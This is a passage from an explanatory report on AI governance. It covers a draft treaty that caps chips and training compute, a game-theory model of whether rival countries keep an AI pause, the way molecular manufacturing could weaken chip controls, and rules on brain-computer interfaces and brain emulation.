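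To enforce the limit, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. Owners couldn't keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable monitoring devices that owners couldn't tamper with.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² operations in about nine days, but would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore train small models without inspectors watching, but couldn't secretly train a large one in a reasonable time.

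Better methods would soon change this. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 100 days. After a little over four years, matching it would take less than 10²² operations, so the developer wouldn't need permission even if inspectors knew about the project. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

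They therefore want to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce. They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the Transformer saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. Progress under the treaty might be slower than threefold a year, because some methods help mainly in large models, but that would only delay the problem.

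AI research is harder to inspect than a data center. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so officials could interview many of them. Officials could also protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. But researchers can discuss an idea privately or test it in a small experiment, and the same mathematics may have harmless uses. Broadening a ban would leave fewer ways around it but would interfere with a lot of ordinary science.

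The treaty doesn't fully deal with the overhang. It lets existing data centers operate and factories keep making chips, as long as the coalition knows where the chips are. If a lab could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations before the treaty, and its available compute grew 16-fold over three years, it could then carry out a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 1,600 times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips, which would make breaking the agreement much slower, but chose to keep them so that people could keep using today's AI.

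This plan depends more on rivals' participation than any of the current rules do. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that another country might catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The coalition would therefore begin by using diplomacy and sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate, and might eventually disrupt their AI projects by other means.

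### How long an agreement can last

Gan's paper examines whether two rivals would keep an agreement to stop improving AI for 36 months. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader becomes harder as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy, so if the leader stops completely, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up.

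Let G be the gap in ability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower's speed is a + δG. If a and δ stay constant, it catches up with a stopped leader in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, learning from the leader has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress at first. Gan's full model, in which compute grows and AI helps with research, gives 81%.

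During the agreement, neither country improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. A leader that looks only at the gap in ability could miss this growing risk.

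Whether both countries keep the agreement depends on what they gain from it. In Gan's example, each country values continued cooperation at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, its rival restarts development and both end up in the race. With a probability q of being caught, cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q).

This requires q to be at least 0.32. An about one-in-three chance of losing the agreement is enough to discourage cheating, so inspectors don't have to catch most cheaters. With q at 0.32, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success, so governments that consider one successful violation a disaster would want much better monitoring.

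Inspectors have to find the violation before the follower catches up. If they would discover it at an average rate of m times a month, and the catch-up time is w months, the chance of finding it in time is

q = 1 − e^(−mw).

Reaching 32% requires m × w to be at least 0.383. When w is 12 months, m has to be at least about 0.032. When w falls to 5.7 months, m has to be roughly twice as high, at about 0.067.

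Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to have a good enough chance of finding a violation. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is shorter than 6.9 months, so the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

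| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring has such a large effect because each country can then afford twice as much of it, so inspectors need only about 3.4 months to have the same chance of finding a violation. At month 31.8, the agreement has just 4.2 months left, too little time for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts as planned. Cheap monitoring therefore protects almost the whole agreement, so chip registers and tamper-resistant monitoring devices could be worth developing long before governments are ready to sign one.

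Rivals with more equal computing power have less time to start cooperating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries would never cooperate at the original cost of monitoring, but they could start if that cost were halved.

Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and cheating, and the cost of monitoring, without evidence from real governments, so the numbers aren't a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The result also depends on the assumption that a country gains a decisive advantage by taking the lead briefly. In the example, the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the end of the takeoff at month 39.6, ahead of even a follower that cheats from the first day. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

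The basic problem is more believable than the exact dates, because anyone who breaks a promise can move faster with more chips. Governments could slow the fall in the follower's catch-up time by limiting chip production. If compute stopped growing, that time would stay at 12 months or more, and the original monitoring would remain affordable. The inspectors in the draft treaty would also help. Gan assumes that a cheater can secretly use all the compute it would have used openly, but a country with inspectors in its data centers could use only the chips it had hidden.

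### If anyone could make processors

A molecular factory that could copy itself would make chip controls much less effective. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an overview of the technology's ethics, repeats an example from Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. If every factory built another each day, there would be enough for every household in the world in about a month.

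In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing to bring global dangers, including an arms race, and thought some form of international regulation might be necessary. They considered the time between development and rapid spread one of the main unknowns. If molecular factories spread within weeks, governments would have to agree on rules in advance.

In the early 2000s, Phoenix and Treder proposed giving people wide access to molecular factories so they could have cheap goods at home. Each factory would be a fairly large, sealed machine, and a central authority would decide which products it could make. Design software could give people a lot of freedom to invent while preventing them from designing weapons or unrestricted factories.

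The same system could limit processors. The authority that approves designs might allow small computers but refuse to approve large numbers of them, or require every processor to report how people use it. This would shift control from today's chip makers to the authority. Whoever ran it would have enormous power over the economy, so countries would probably struggle to agree on who should run it.

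The plan would also have to prevent every serious escape, because a person who gets one unrestricted factory can use it to make more factories, while a smuggler who steals 1,000 H100s can't use them to make more H100s. A government could still watch for large purchases of raw materials, but a small project might not need many.

Without such control, chip rules would lose most of the advantages that Sastry and colleagues describe. Nobody would need a specialized manufacturer, so refusing to sell chips would no longer work. Inspectors would also learn much less from electricity use. By Drexler's figures, a training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 100 days would draw a little more than one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. Inspectors would have trouble finding such a computer, though they could still calculate its computing power if they did.

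Better methods also weaken compute rules, but more slowly. If they improved threefold a year, they would take about seven and a half years to reduce the compute needed for a given model by as much as Drexler's 3,500-fold efficiency gain. Regulators could respond to either change by restricting research, but they would have to identify the dangerous research early. For molecular manufacturing, they should have time unless very capable AI suddenly speeds up the work.

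More conventional sources of abundant computing would be easier to regulate. A new kind of optical or reversible chip would probably still come from a few large factories. Robots could greatly increase production, but their factories would be visible and would need a lot of electricity. In those cases, governments would have to update their thresholds quickly but could still use the same basic controls.

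### Restrictions on brain-computer interfaces

Regulators have more ordinary reasons to restrict brain-computer interfaces. A surgeon can injure a patient while implanting one, and the device may fail years later. In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration before testing a brain implant in people. These rules are easier to enforce than limits on AI research because a trial needs hospitals, surgeons and volunteers.

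Privacy is another concern, because brain recordings can reveal information that a person didn't mean to share. Kunz and colleagues, who decoded words that people spoke silently to themselves, also tested a safeguard that required the user to think of a password before the decoder would respond. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information obtained from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Such laws mainly restrict what companies do with recordings, but they could slow research by making it harder for companies to combine data from many people.

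A patient who can't speak may reasonably accept a risky operation to get an implant, but a healthy person has much less to gain. If implants ever improved healthy people's performance at work, employers or armies might pressure them to have the operation, and those who couldn't afford it might fall behind. A regulator could approve a device for patients but forbid companies from selling it to healthy people. That ban would be hard to maintain if other countries allowed enhancement and gained an advantage from it, though current interfaces don't offer one.

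Limits on compute would barely affect this research. One speech decoder took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, less than 1/3,000 of the level at which the draft treaty would require monitoring. Limits on surgery would matter much more, because interface researchers are short of recordings. Computers and decoders would keep improving during a ban on implants, but researchers would still need years of operations and trials after it ended.

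Brain emulation would be easier to catch with compute rules. Running one human emulation might take 20,000 H100s, so the draft treaty would require the emulation's owners to keep it in a monitored data center. But the treaty's limit on training runs might not apply to a model built by scanning a brain. Governments that wanted to restrict emulation would need separate rules, and would have to decide whether shutting down an emulation could harm the person it reproduced.
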